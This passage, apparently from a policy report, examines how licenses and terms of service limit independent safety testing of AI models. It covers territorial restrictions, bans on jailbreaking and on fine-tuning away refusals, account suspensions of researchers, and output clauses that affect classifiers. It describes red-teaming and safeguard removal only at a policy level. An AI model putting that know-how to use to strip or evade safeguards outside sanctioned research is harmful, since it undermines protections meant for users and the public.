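Tencent's license comes closer because it forbids licensees to "distribute, or display" the model's "Output or results" outside the Territory, which excludes the UK and South Korea. On a literal reading, an evaluator in Toronto who is allowed to use the model could not show sample outputs at a conference in London. She might also be in breach if she posted them on a website that people in Seoul can read.

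It is unclear whether "results" includes benchmark scores. The word would most naturally mean whatever the model produces, but the license already defines "Output" as the information and content the model produces, and it lists "results" separately without a definition. A cautious lawyer could therefore conclude that "results" covers something more. Because Tencent claims no rights in outputs, it would probably have to enforce the clause as a contract, and a reader in London who reposts the scores has not agreed to that contract.

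Researchers may also want to publish the modified model so that others can repeat the attack. Tencent's license lets them share it only with people in the Territory. Meta's license doesn't limit recipients this way, but sharing Llama 4 without its safeguards closely resembles facilitating circumvention.

### Termination and changes to the terms

Other researchers may try to reproduce a result months or years later. The Apache 2.0 copyright license is irrevocable, so an evaluator can keep the weights and use them again. Tencent and Meta may each end their agreements over any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Anyone contesting Tencent's decision has to go to court in Hong Kong, while Meta's license names the courts of California.

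Under Nvidia's October 2025 license, an evaluator who bypasses a guardrail loses her rights without notice from Nvidia, so she might not know it. Chae and colleagues found that breaching the use restrictions for Google's Gemma, DeepSeek or Stable Diffusion can lead the developer to restrict usage, whereas breaching the Llama 4 policy can lead to termination.

The terms can also change after an evaluator has started work. Tencent may update its use policy, although the copy attached to the September 2025 license had not changed since November 2024. Under Nvidia's October 2025 license, Nvidia can update the terms at any time to comply with legal requirements, and users must accept the new version or stop using the model. Meta's policy gives a web address for the "most recent copy" but doesn't specify whether a new version binds people who accepted an old one.

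Some researchers avoid models because of their license terms. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), a paper on extracting information from geological documents, excluded Llama 3 and several older Gemma models because their licenses restrict derivative models or let the developer change the terms unilaterally. Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0, met the paper's licensing criterion.

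A model can be hard to get even with a valid license. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download process and recommends Llama 3.3 70B instead. The newer model is little help to someone who wants to reproduce a result from the older one, though the license allows people who still have a copy of the older model to share it.

When a developer restricts downloads on Hugging Face, the site grants access to individuals rather than organizations, so each team member has to apply. In the forum thread *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a student in France reported that Meta had refused all their requests for Llama 3.0 and 3.1, in under 30 seconds and without explanation. The EU exclusion does not cover these text models. The student switched to a Qwen model. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of discussions on Hugging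 Face, also found that access and licensing were a major obstacle, particularly for Llama.

### The same test in London and Paris

Suppose two small testing companies, one in London and one in Paris, plan to run the same experiment on a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, Llama 4 Scout and Hunyuan-7B. Each company will send several hundred harmful requests to each model and count the refusals, then fine-tune the model to remove the refusals and send the requests again. The conclusions about Qwen's license would also apply to a model under the MIT license.

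| | Qwen (Apache 2.0) | Llama 4 Scout | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it in London | Yes | Yes | No license |
| Run it in Paris | Yes | No license | No license |
| Remove its refusals | Yes | Only with Meta's permission | Forbidden |
| Publish scores | Yes | Yes | Unclear in the EU, UK and South Korea |
| Keep the weights | Yes | Unless Meta ends the agreement over a breach | Unless Tencent ends the agreement over a breach |

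The last three rows describe the position of someone who has a license to begin with.

The London company can compare Qwen and Llama 4 in the first half of the experiment, provided its requests avoid content that Meta bans outright, such as malware. The Paris company may use only Qwen, so it can't compare models. A company in Toronto could test all three models, and one in Seoul could test Qwen and Llama 4. If the London and Paris companies wanted to check each other's measurements for a joint paper, they could use only Qwen.

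The Paris company could prompt Llama 4 through a finished product that someone else has built on it. The company could not fine-tune the model that way, and it would have to follow the product's own terms.

Location hardly matters for the second half. Without special permission, all four companies may remove the refusals from Qwen, but none may remove them from Meta's or Tencent's model. If Meta and Tencent replaced their territorial terms with a single worldwide grant, the Paris company could count refusals on all three models, but all four companies would still need special permission to run the bypass test on Meta's and Tencent's.

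Lacking a license does not by itself make a test illegal. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, so the Paris company might not infringe copyright by running Llama 4. If Tencent's Hunyuan license does not apply in London, it is hard to see how its contractual bans could bind someone who uses the model there. A cautious company would probably still leave the model out of its tests.

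### Asking Meta for permission

Meta's FAQ invites researchers, academic institutions and government agencies to write in if the license or the use policy prohibits what they want to do, or if they are unsure whether it does. Meta will "consider requests on a case-by-case basis". Both companies in the example could ask, since the policy contains both the EU exclusion and the ban on circumvention. Tencent's license has no equivalent offer for researchers.

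Asking Meta for permission could help a team that has one project and plenty of time, but the FAQ gives no criteria, deadline or right of appeal. It also lets Meta decide who may attack its own model. An evaluator who has published embarrassing findings may wonder whether Meta will approve her next request, and readers can't tell whether the approved studies are a fair sample of those proposed. Permission for one team would not necessarily cover another team that wants to repeat the work. A study comparing models from several developers would also need separate permission from each of the others.

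### Has anyone enforced a license against an evaluator?

A developer has much less power over a downloaded model than over a hosted one. The developer has no account to suspend, and the files keep working regardless of the license terms. Meta says it cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users send them to Meta or publish them.

There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer enforcing an open-weight license against someone for testing a model's safety. Researchers also publish this kind of work openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites nine publications to support its statement that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The practical risk to an academic who publishes a bypass test therefore looks small. But the public might never learn about a letter from a developer's lawyers or a study that a university's lawyers stopped.

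*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes the nearest example, which involved a model's publisher rather than an evaluator. Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Its staff cited a custom license on one of the model's components, which they took to forbid the model's political use. The platform acted without a court ruling, and it could also remove a modified model that an evaluator posts for others to check.

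Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards are also easier to catch than criminals who do the same, because evaluators publish their methods under their own names. Use restrictions may discourage research even if nobody enforces them, because people who want to comply have to work out whether their use is allowed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Japanese models, makes this point in explaining why the developers chose the Apache 2.0 license.

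### Newer models and older ones

Several of these restrictions do not apply to the same companies' latest models. Tencent released its Hy3 language model worldwide under Apache 2.0 in July 2026. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that this removed the preview version's geographic restrictions. Tencent is now working with a South Korean company to offer Hy3 in South Korea. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model, under Apache 2.0 in August.

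Both companies in the example could run their full experiment on these two models. But the older models remain under their original terms, and evaluators need to test those models to find out whether a developer's safeguards are improving. The Paris company is allowed to try to break Muse Glimmer's safeguards, but it has no license to test whether Llama 4's were easier to break.

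## What do the terms of hosted models do to independent evaluators?

The developer of a hosted model can inspect an evaluator's prompts and close her account without having to prove to anyone that she broke a rule. Terms of service are therefore easier to enforce than an open-weight license, even when the wording is much the same.

### How developers detect and punish testing

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a Safeguards Team monitors use of the company's products. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit or cut off their access. An earlier version of the policy described what Anthropic might do after learning of a violation, which is a higher bar than suspecting one.

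According to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections. It notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, and they can appeal restrictions. After repeated violations, Google may restrict a user's Google account as well as their use of its AI products, which is a serious risk for researchers who test from the account that holds their email.

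A safety tester can easily look suspicious, because her work resembles misuse. She may send hundreds of requests for malware and reword each one until it works. She may also hide her purpose, so that the model responds as it would to a real attacker. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off biology researchers who had reportedly evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured what their work was for. The company did not know whether they meant any harm. The researchers weren't testing Claude's safety, but the case suggests that a suspicious pattern of behavior can be enough to lose access. Acting on suspicion seems a sensible way to deal with attackers, since a developer that waited for proof of intent would sometimes act too late.

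A suspension can also affect a tester's colleagues. Anthropic bars banned users from returning through another account and bars other people from giving them access, so a colleague who lent a banned tester a login would also breach the terms.

### What researchers reported in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) gives the most detailed account of how such terms affect testers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) The paper compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic described in some detail how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation for blocking a prompt, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and no company did all three.

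OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also promised some protection to people who looked for security flaws in good faith. These promises mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts, although OpenAI extended its promise to academic safety research after seeing a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A researcher could therefore follow every published rule and still not know whether she was protected, and the company making that decision might be embarrassed by her findings. Cohere instead allowed adversarial attacks on its models, provided that testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

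Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done.

The paper describes one case, involving the artist Reid Southen, who is also one of its authors. Southen investigated what Southen and Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification and gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop suspended users from opening new accounts.

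Midjourney's terms at the time warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a penalty for research into copyright. The quoted sentence is about infringement rather than research, but someone who asks an image generator for famous film characters to test whether it copies them might reasonably worry about it.

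None of these companies is reported to have sued a tester. The closest example in the paper is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The paper also describes chilling effects, in which researchers avoid or tone down work because they fear the consequences. Some waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, or chose milder attacks, such as ones that produce text rather than images. This account rests on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not a survey. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research altogether, which could make the deterrent look weaker than it was. But the people in the sample were arguing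 for a change in company policy, so they had reason to remember the obstacles.

They also observed that most of this research focused on Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's models. Nobody could suspend a researcher who ran Llama 2 on her own machine. OpenAI's models were capable and widely used, and the company was often lax about enforcing its policy. If that is right, outside testing was concentrated partly on the models whose developers were least able or inclined to stop it.

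Later publication counts show a similar concentration. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. OpenAI's closed models appeared in 19,619 papers and Meta's open-weight models in 15,126, compared with 4,793 for Google's closed models and 3,383 for Anthropic's. But these papers cover the whole field, not just safety testing, and OpenAI's early lead and popularity could explain its numbers even if its terms had no effect.

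### The rules in late 2026

Four large developers still forbid attempts to get past their models' safeguards. The rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's policy, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the maker of the Grok models, formerly called xAI.

| Developer | What it forbids | Who may be exempt |
|---|---|---|
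| OpenAI | "Circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Specific partners, case by case |
| Anthropic | Bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection | Anyone with Anthropic's prior authorization |
| Google | Content that helps people get around safety filters | Possible exceptions on scientific, educational and some other grounds |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Its official red team, or anyone with its written consent |

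(Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model gives an answer it would normally refuse. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the material a model reads.)

OpenAI's policy bans customers from using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" but does not define the phrase. It could mean tests of OpenAI's own models, tests of other people's systems with OpenAI's models, or both. The same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within OpenAI's limits on training other models. A researcher who counts how often a GPT model refuses harmful requests is evaluating the model, but arguably also testing its safety without having been asked.

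OpenAI invites some testing. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* pays people who report certain flaws, but excludes general ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. The company also periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. Researchers apply to its *Bio Bug Bounty* with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement. They then have permission to attack a model, but OpenAI chooses who takes part and which model they test, and the agreement may limit what the testers can publish.

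Anthropic's rule may cover more than deliberate tricks. It describes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing guardrails and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. Read literally, that could include a test in which a researcher simply asks for something harmful and records whether Claude refuses. People in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs. These programs help people use Claude for sensitive work, but the policy doesn't present them as permission to attack Claude itself.

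Google's exceptions look the most generous on paper. Its blog post *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes them as covering certain academic and journalistic uses. But the policy says only that Google "may make exceptions" and gives no way to apply for one, so a researcher might find out whether she qualifies only after Google has objected to her prompts.

SpaceXSI now requires written consent to circumvent safeguards, whereas an earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* required the company's "official blessing". Written consent may be harder to get, but it gives testers a document they can show their university's lawyers.

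### Asking for permission

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) gives a rare documented example of terms changing a study. The researchers attacked only models they had permission to attack, either through a license or from the institution concerned. They had authorized access to one family of proprietary models. They asked several other organizations for permission to test closed models, got no response, and left those models out. Their main experiments used five open-weight models as targets.

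This is better evidence than a general report of anxiety, because the authors say what they did and why. It doesn't show how often researchers ask, how often companies agree, or how many researchers run their attacks without asking.

Researchers who reach a model through an intermediary may need the intermediary's permission as well as the developer's. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* describes adversarial testing as valuable to AI safety research but requires approval for it. Klyman points out that companies that distribute other developers' models have their own use policies, which don't match the developers' exactly. OpenRouter's approval therefore may not satisfy the developer.

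### Where the terms differ

Shared wording in the four developers' terms would help a jailbreak researcher only a little. She would have less to read, and the wording might settle what counts as a bypass, but she would still have to ask all four for permission.

Differences between developers' terms matter more for research that some developers allow and others don't. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Their summary sorts the rules into 15 categories, only four of which appear for all five companies: illegal activities, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform, which often includes breaching guardrails. The count is rough because the researchers took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, and because they leave DeepSeek blank for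 fraud in the summary but report some language on it in all five companies' terms in the text.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether models misread the emotions of people from some backgrounds more than others. Anthropic forbids building or supporting techniques that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and educational settings, with the same exception. She might be able to run the study on public social media posts with a GPT model but not with Claude, although OpenAI's separate rules on profiling people could also restrict it.

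Rules on political persuasion also differ between developers and change over time. Klyman found that Anthropic was among the developers that restricted political uses in April 2024. Anthropic's current policy targets deceptive political content and has no general ban on campaigning, while OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying. A project can therefore become easier or harder if the terms change before it ends.

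Davidson and colleagues found Google's terms the hardest to work out, because one set covers the Gemini API, another covers Google's APIs in general, and a third covers generative AI. They also noted that OpenAI requires review and approval for national security uses but found no direct link for requesting it. Funders with military ties and security researchers might avoid OpenAI's models for that reason. This is a prediction from reading the terms. Davidson and colleagues did not interview affected researchers but suggested doing so as a next step.

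### Testing a competitor's model

Developers also want to compare their models with their rivals' models, which raises the question of when an evaluation helps a competitor. OpenAI permits benchmarking, but its restrictions on training apply if a company later uses outputs from an evaluation to train a substitute for OpenAI's models. SpaceXSI forbids customers to use its service or outputs to develop competing products, directly or indirectly. A rival's safety team could argue that it is only measuring Grok, not building a product. That argument is weaker if the team passes its findings to colleagues who use them to improve the rival's own model, even though making models safer is a main purpose of such comparisons.

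A similar problem arises when a researcher uses one hosted model to attack another. Anthropic forbids the use of its products to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If she has Claude write jailbreaks for Grok, she may breach Anthropic's terms as well as SpaceXSI's, and it is unclear whether SpaceXSI's consent would satisfy Anthropic. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the main attacker and the hosted Gemini 3.8 Flash only to judge the results. Judging is less likely to cause problems, since Klyman notes that content rules generally apply to requests for harmful material and that models will classify such material when asked.

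### What access programs add

Developers, universities and public agencies also run programs that give researchers free accounts, credits or computing time. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined 15 of these programs as they stood on September 19, 2026, and included ten in the analysis. Developers ran six of the ten, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Lavinda expected many hidden prerequisites, or steps that a researcher's institution had to complete but the program did not list as eligibility conditions, but found only three across the ten programs.

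The programs were much vaguer about what happens after an award. Six did not specify how long access lasts, and seven did not report whether recipients used their access or what came of it. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents found that eight or nine programs had no clear path from the award to the intended use unless the researcher's institution took further action. That count includes possible and unclear obstacles as well as confirmed ones. The two readings agreed only modestly on which programs to count, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

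Lavinda also followed one award at a US university. Anthropic had granted Lavinda's research group a workspace with 25 seats, but the university required staff to consult its technology department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked for a decision and 18 days later had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case, studied by the person who experienced it, and 18 days is not very long for a university, but it shows that a researcher can have a developer's permission and still be waiting for her employer's.

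Most of these programs support scientists who want to use AI in their work, and few are specifically for people who test models. Lavinda did not record whether a program lifts the developer's rules against bypassing safeguards. Free credits reduce the cost of a jailbreak study, but they may not come with permission to run one.

Permission to attack a model also doesn't settle how much of it the evaluator can examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels:

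- **AL1:** evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, and they receive minimal information.
- **AL2:** they also get limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about the model.
- **AL3:** they get full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information.

At all three levels, the developer has agreed to cooperate. An ordinary customer gets less than AL1 can offer, because she can test only the released product, which may already be causing harm. Even invited evaluators can be short of time. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organization Apollo, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

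Developers have reasons to limit deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and architecture, and that details the evaluator learns about its safety filters could help attackers if they leaked. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. The researchers think companies could manage these risks with technical controls and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do.

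### Filters, cost and retired models

Even if every developer's terms allowed safety testing, the safety filters that many developers run alongside their models would remain one obstacle. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a hosted system refuses a request, an outsider can't easily tell whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model itself declined, or the website cut the answer short. An evaluator trying to measure how dangerous a model's knowledge is may therefore be measuring its filter instead. She would need access to a version without the filter, which permission to jailbreak the public product doesn't give her.

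Request limits can also make a sample too small for reliable statistics. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers prohibits bypassing usage limits, so spreading a large test over several accounts could breach it.

Dong and colleagues found that researchers in richer countries tended to use open-weight models more often, while the use of closed models had the weakest link with national wealth. They suggest this is because researchers can pay for access to a hosted model without owning computing equipment. Because of this cost, switching to open-weight models to escape a developer's terms may be easiest for researchers at well-funded institutions.

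When a developer retires a hosted model, it can prevent others from repeating finished studies that used it. Of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the developer had since withdrawn or scheduled for withdrawal. About a third used at least one version that had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these developers had shut down, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service. Papers gave the exact version in only 14% of mentions of these models, which makes it hard to know which version a result is about even while the service still runs.

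## Can safety tools and datasets be built from several models at once?

A filter for harmful text has to work whichever model wrote the text. Researchers therefore often train such filters, called classifiers, on answers from several models, since models phrase, soften or refuse things differently. A red-teaming dataset may likewise pair each attack with several models' answers. Researchers also fine-tune or merge models to make test models with known flaws. Some publish interpretability tools, such as small networks trained on a model's internal activity to identify the concepts the model represents.

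A researcher who only compares models can follow each license separately and drop a model whose terms don't suit her. If she trains a classifier on three models' answers, the terms of all three may apply to it at once, and she can't easily remove one model's contribution afterward.

### How terms combine

Someone who combines models may do only what every license permits, and must do everything that any of the licenses requires. If license *i* permits the set of acts *P*ᵢ and imposes the set of duties *D*ᵢ, then for *n* licenses:

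permitted acts = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

duties = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ

Each added license can only reduce the permissions and add to the duties. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) defines two licenses as compatible when their combined duties and prohibitions don't contradict each other. Under that definition, two compatible licenses can still leave a researcher allowed to do very little.

With *n* different licenses there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so eight licenses give 28 pairs. Another model under the same license adds no pairs. The seven models in *The Truth Was Never Gone* came with four sets of terms, which makes 6 pairs instead of 21. Eight models under one license would need no comparison, although that license might still forbid the work.

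Checking model licenses two at a time can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose one license requires the finished tool to be licensed under X or Y, another requires Y or Z, and a third requires X or Z. Any two of them share an option, but no option satisfies all three.

The rule also often overstates the problem, because a license matters only if its terms apply to the finished tool. Merging or fine-tuning a model copies its weights, so the license's terms on derivative models apply. Training on a model's answers copies no weights, and only some licenses have terms that cover it. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which describes software for exploring such dependencies, calls this kind of link implicit.

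Merges are rare, making up 4% of the recorded dependencies between models on Hugging Face, according to *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuned models made up 50%, adapters (small add-ons to a model) 33% and compressed versions 10%. Of these, only a merge needs more than one parent model, and the parents usually have to share an architecture, so they often come from the same family and have the same license. These categories don't cover training on another model's outputs, which is where several developers' terms are most likely to apply at once.

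### Output clauses in open-weight licenses

Apache 2.0, MIT and most other standard licenses have no clause on what a model produces, even when they restrict the model itself. In *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a license-checking program on a hypothetical product that combined two models under noncommercial Creative Commons licenses. The program reported errors when the product was a paid service, but none when the seller offered only text the combined model had written. The licenses of models like these probably don't apply to a dataset of their answers.

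Some custom licenses restrict how a model's outputs can be used. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses banned using them to improve "any other large language model". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the same ban more broadly, as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The difference matters for safety filters, because many classifiers are small models rather than large language models. Someone could train such a classifier on Llama 3's answers under the license text, but not under Meta's explanation of it.

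Meta dropped the ban in July 2024, when the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) replaced it with the naming rule for distributed models that the Llama 4 license also contains. Meta's FAQ gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1 to generate training data for a new model and has to call that model "Llama Xxxx". The developer doesn't have to display "Built with Llama", because the new model may contain no part of Llama.

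The naming duty sets no minimum amount of Llama data, so a classifier trained on a million examples would need "Llama" in its name even if only a few hundred came from Llama. Users might then assume that the classifier is a version of Llama or works only on Llama's answers. The duty applies to models but not datasets, so a researcher can give a collection of Llama's answers any name.

A clause requiring a tool's name to begin with the model developer's brand is a small nuisance when the tool uses only that developer's models. If a second developer adopted the same clause with its own brand, a tool trained on outputs from both developers' models could not be released without breaking one of the licenses, because its name can't begin with two different words. Each clause would be easy to follow alone, so the conflict would come purely from license fragmentation.

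### A classifier trained on three models' answers

Suppose a researcher in Toronto puts several thousand harmful questions to a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, to Llama 4 and to a Hunyuan language model under Tencent's September 2025 license. People label each answer as harmful or harmless. She wants to train her own small classifier on the labeled answers and publish it on Hugging Face. This example leaves aside whether the use policies let her collect the answers.

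Qwen's license adds no further conditions. Llama 4's license requires her to begin the classifier's name with "Llama". The main obstacle is Tencent's license, which forbids using a Hunyuan model's outputs "to improve any other AI model". The ban covers the training itself, so it applies even if she keeps the classifier private.

Tencent's ban on using outputs to improve other models seems to cover building a new classifier too. A researcher could argue otherwise because the ban says only "improve", while Meta's clause covers using outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model. But Tencent exempts Hunyuan derivatives from its ban, and its definition of a derivative includes newly created models. That exemption would be partly pointless if the ban didn't apply to new models.

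Her other hope is that the classifier counts as a Hunyuan derivative and therefore falls under the exemption. Tencent's definition covers:

- modifications of Hunyuan
- works "based on" Hunyuan
- other models made by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs, so that they "perform similarly" to Hunyuan

Her classifier sorts text into two groups and can't write an answer, so it doesn't perform similarly to Hunyuan. People supplied its labels, so it didn't learn those from Hunyuan either. She might argue that it is "based on" Hunyuan, but if that phrase covered every model trained on Hunyuan's outputs, the test of similar performance would be redundant. The classifier is probably not a derivative, so the ban probably applies.

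A different design could change that. If she fine-tuned a Hunyuan model into a classifier, the classifier would clearly be a modification of the model. If she asked Hunyuan to judge which answers were harmful and trained her classifier to copy those judgments, it would at least perform similarly on that one task. So a classifier that imitates Hunyuan fares better under Tencent's license than one that has only learned to recognize Hunyuan's harmful answers. The drafters probably did not have safety filters in mind.

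If the classifier counted as a derivative under Tencent's license, she could distribute it only outside the EU, the UK and South Korea, which an ordinary public download page doesn't ensure. She would also have to give recipients a copy of the license and a notice file, and make Tencent's use restrictions an enforceable part of her own terms, so she couldn't release the classifier under plain Apache 2.0. The naming terms would not conflict, because Tencent only encourages a "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan" label.

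| Version of the classifier | May she train it? | How she may release it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from all three models, labeled by people | Probably only with Tencent's permission | Same |
| The same answers, used to fine-tune a Hunyuan model | Yes | Outside the EU, UK and South Korea, with Tencent's restrictions and a name beginning with "Llama" |
| Answers from Qwen and Llama 4 | Yes | Worldwide, under a license of her choice, with a name beginning with "Llama" |
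| Answers from Qwen only | Yes | Worldwide, under a license and name of her choice |

The three licenses don't contradict each other here. Tencent's ban would block the classifier even if she trained it only on Hunyuan's answers, and she would be worse off if all three developers adopted Tencent's terms. Because the licenses differ, she has to read all three, and she risks discovering the problem only after she has trained the classifier and can't remove Hunyuan's answers from it.

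### Datasets and interpretability tools

She could publish the labeled answers instead of the classifier. Under Tencent's license, outputs are not derivatives by themselves, so the duty to pass on its use restrictions doesn't clearly apply to them. But the territorial limit also covers outputs, and she may not "encourage or permit" anyone else to break the license. Advertising the dataset as training material for filters might do that. Offering it for measurement would be safer, because counting how often a filter misses harmful text doesn't improve any model. If the filter's developer had accepted Tencent's terms, however, retraining the filter on those mistakes would fall under the ban on improving other models.

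A dataset has a practical advantage over a classifier because its creator can put each model's answers in a separate file with its own terms attached, and users can leave out the files they have no right to use.

Interpretability tools can often be separated by model in the same way, because researchers usually train one for each model. A tool trained on Llama 4's internal activity is arguably an AI model created with Meta's materials, so its name would have to begin with "Llama". The matching tool for Qwen would be free of conditions. The two can appear in one collection without affecting each other. But a single network trained on the internals of both models, to find concepts they share, is again a combined work.

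### Bans on training competing models

Most developers of hosted models restrict what customers may train on the outputs, and the four models a safety researcher most wants to cover may all be hosted. In March 2023, OpenAI already had a clause against using outputs to develop "models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023).

Whether a safety classifier competes with OpenAI is debatable, because the company is best known for models that write text but also offers developers a moderation service that flags harmful content. Either way, OpenAI's *Business terms* let customers use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute the models. This exception covers a company that builds a private filter from GPT answers, but not an academic group that wants others to use and check its filter. The group would have to argue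 that its filter doesn't compete with OpenAI.

Researchers with university accounts may face tighter limits. The list of forbidden uses in OpenAI's *Education terms* includes the ban on competing models, with no exception for classifiers. It also forbids extracting outputs automatically, which is how researchers would collect thousands of answers.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers also affects how much a breach could cost. Neither side can normally claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but this limit doesn't apply if the customer breaks the restrictions on use, which include the ban on competing models. A separate cap limits most claims to what the customer paid OpenAI over the previous 12 months, which might be a few hundred dollars for a small research group. But the cap doesn't cover willful misconduct, and a researcher who knowingly trained a model in breach of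 the ban might be accused of it.

Anthropic's rules look more permissive for safety tools. According to the company's page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers may train models that don't compete with Claude, such as content categorization systems, but not general-purpose chatbots. This seems to allow a harmful-content classifier, and the page doesn't require the classifier to be kept private. But the list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A standard way to build a content categorization system is to have Claude label each text as harmful or harmless and train the classifier to predict those labels, which makes them training targets. Anthropic probably means to stop people from copying Claude's style and abilities, but a cautious researcher would ask for written permission.

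Anthropic also forbids customers from helping anyone else train a competing model. A red-teaming dataset that contains Claude's full answers could help someone build a chatbot, but one with only the labels would help much less.

As with combined licenses, a classifier trained on both GPT's and Claude's answers would have to comply with both companies' terms. If it relies on OpenAI's exception, nobody outside the research group could use it, even though Anthropic's terms are more generous.

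Developers have a case for these bans. Anthropic's reasons include the cost of making Claude safe and the fact that a model trained on Claude's answers won't have Claude's safety measures. The second reason is strongest when the new model is a chatbot. A classifier that only outputs a label can't give anyone instructions for making a weapon, though an attacker could use it to find wording that gets past safeguards.

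The bans may also be less enforceable than they appear. Henderson and Lemley think that terms against competition are even less likely to hold up in court than terms against misuse, because they may conflict with antitrust law and other limits on contracts. They also point out that companies disclaim ownership of outputs, or assign it to users, and then forbid those users to compete with them. The terms also don't bind people who merely find outputs online. But a researcher who has accepted the Llama license for another project has agreed to its naming rule for "any outputs or results", however she got them. A lab that works with many models is therefore bound by more terms than a newcomer who uses the same dataset.

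### How ModelGo detects conflicts

Few research groups can pay a lawyer to compare 28 pairs of licenses. ModelGo is a research project that tries to automate the comparison with a program called MG Analyzer. The ModelGo researchers have also drafted licenses of their own.

1. **Describe the project.** The user lists every model, dataset and piece of software with its license, and every action performed on them. The actions include combining, modifying, training, distilling and generating outputs.
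2. **Connect the parts.** The program turns the list into a graph and works out what each product contains. It distinguishes a model whose weights end up inside the product from one that only supplied training data.
3. **Apply the license rules.** The researchers have translated each license into rules that a computer can follow. For example, one rule covers code under the GPL that someone combines with other code. It classes the result as a derivative, requires a compatible license and adds duties such as disclosing the source.
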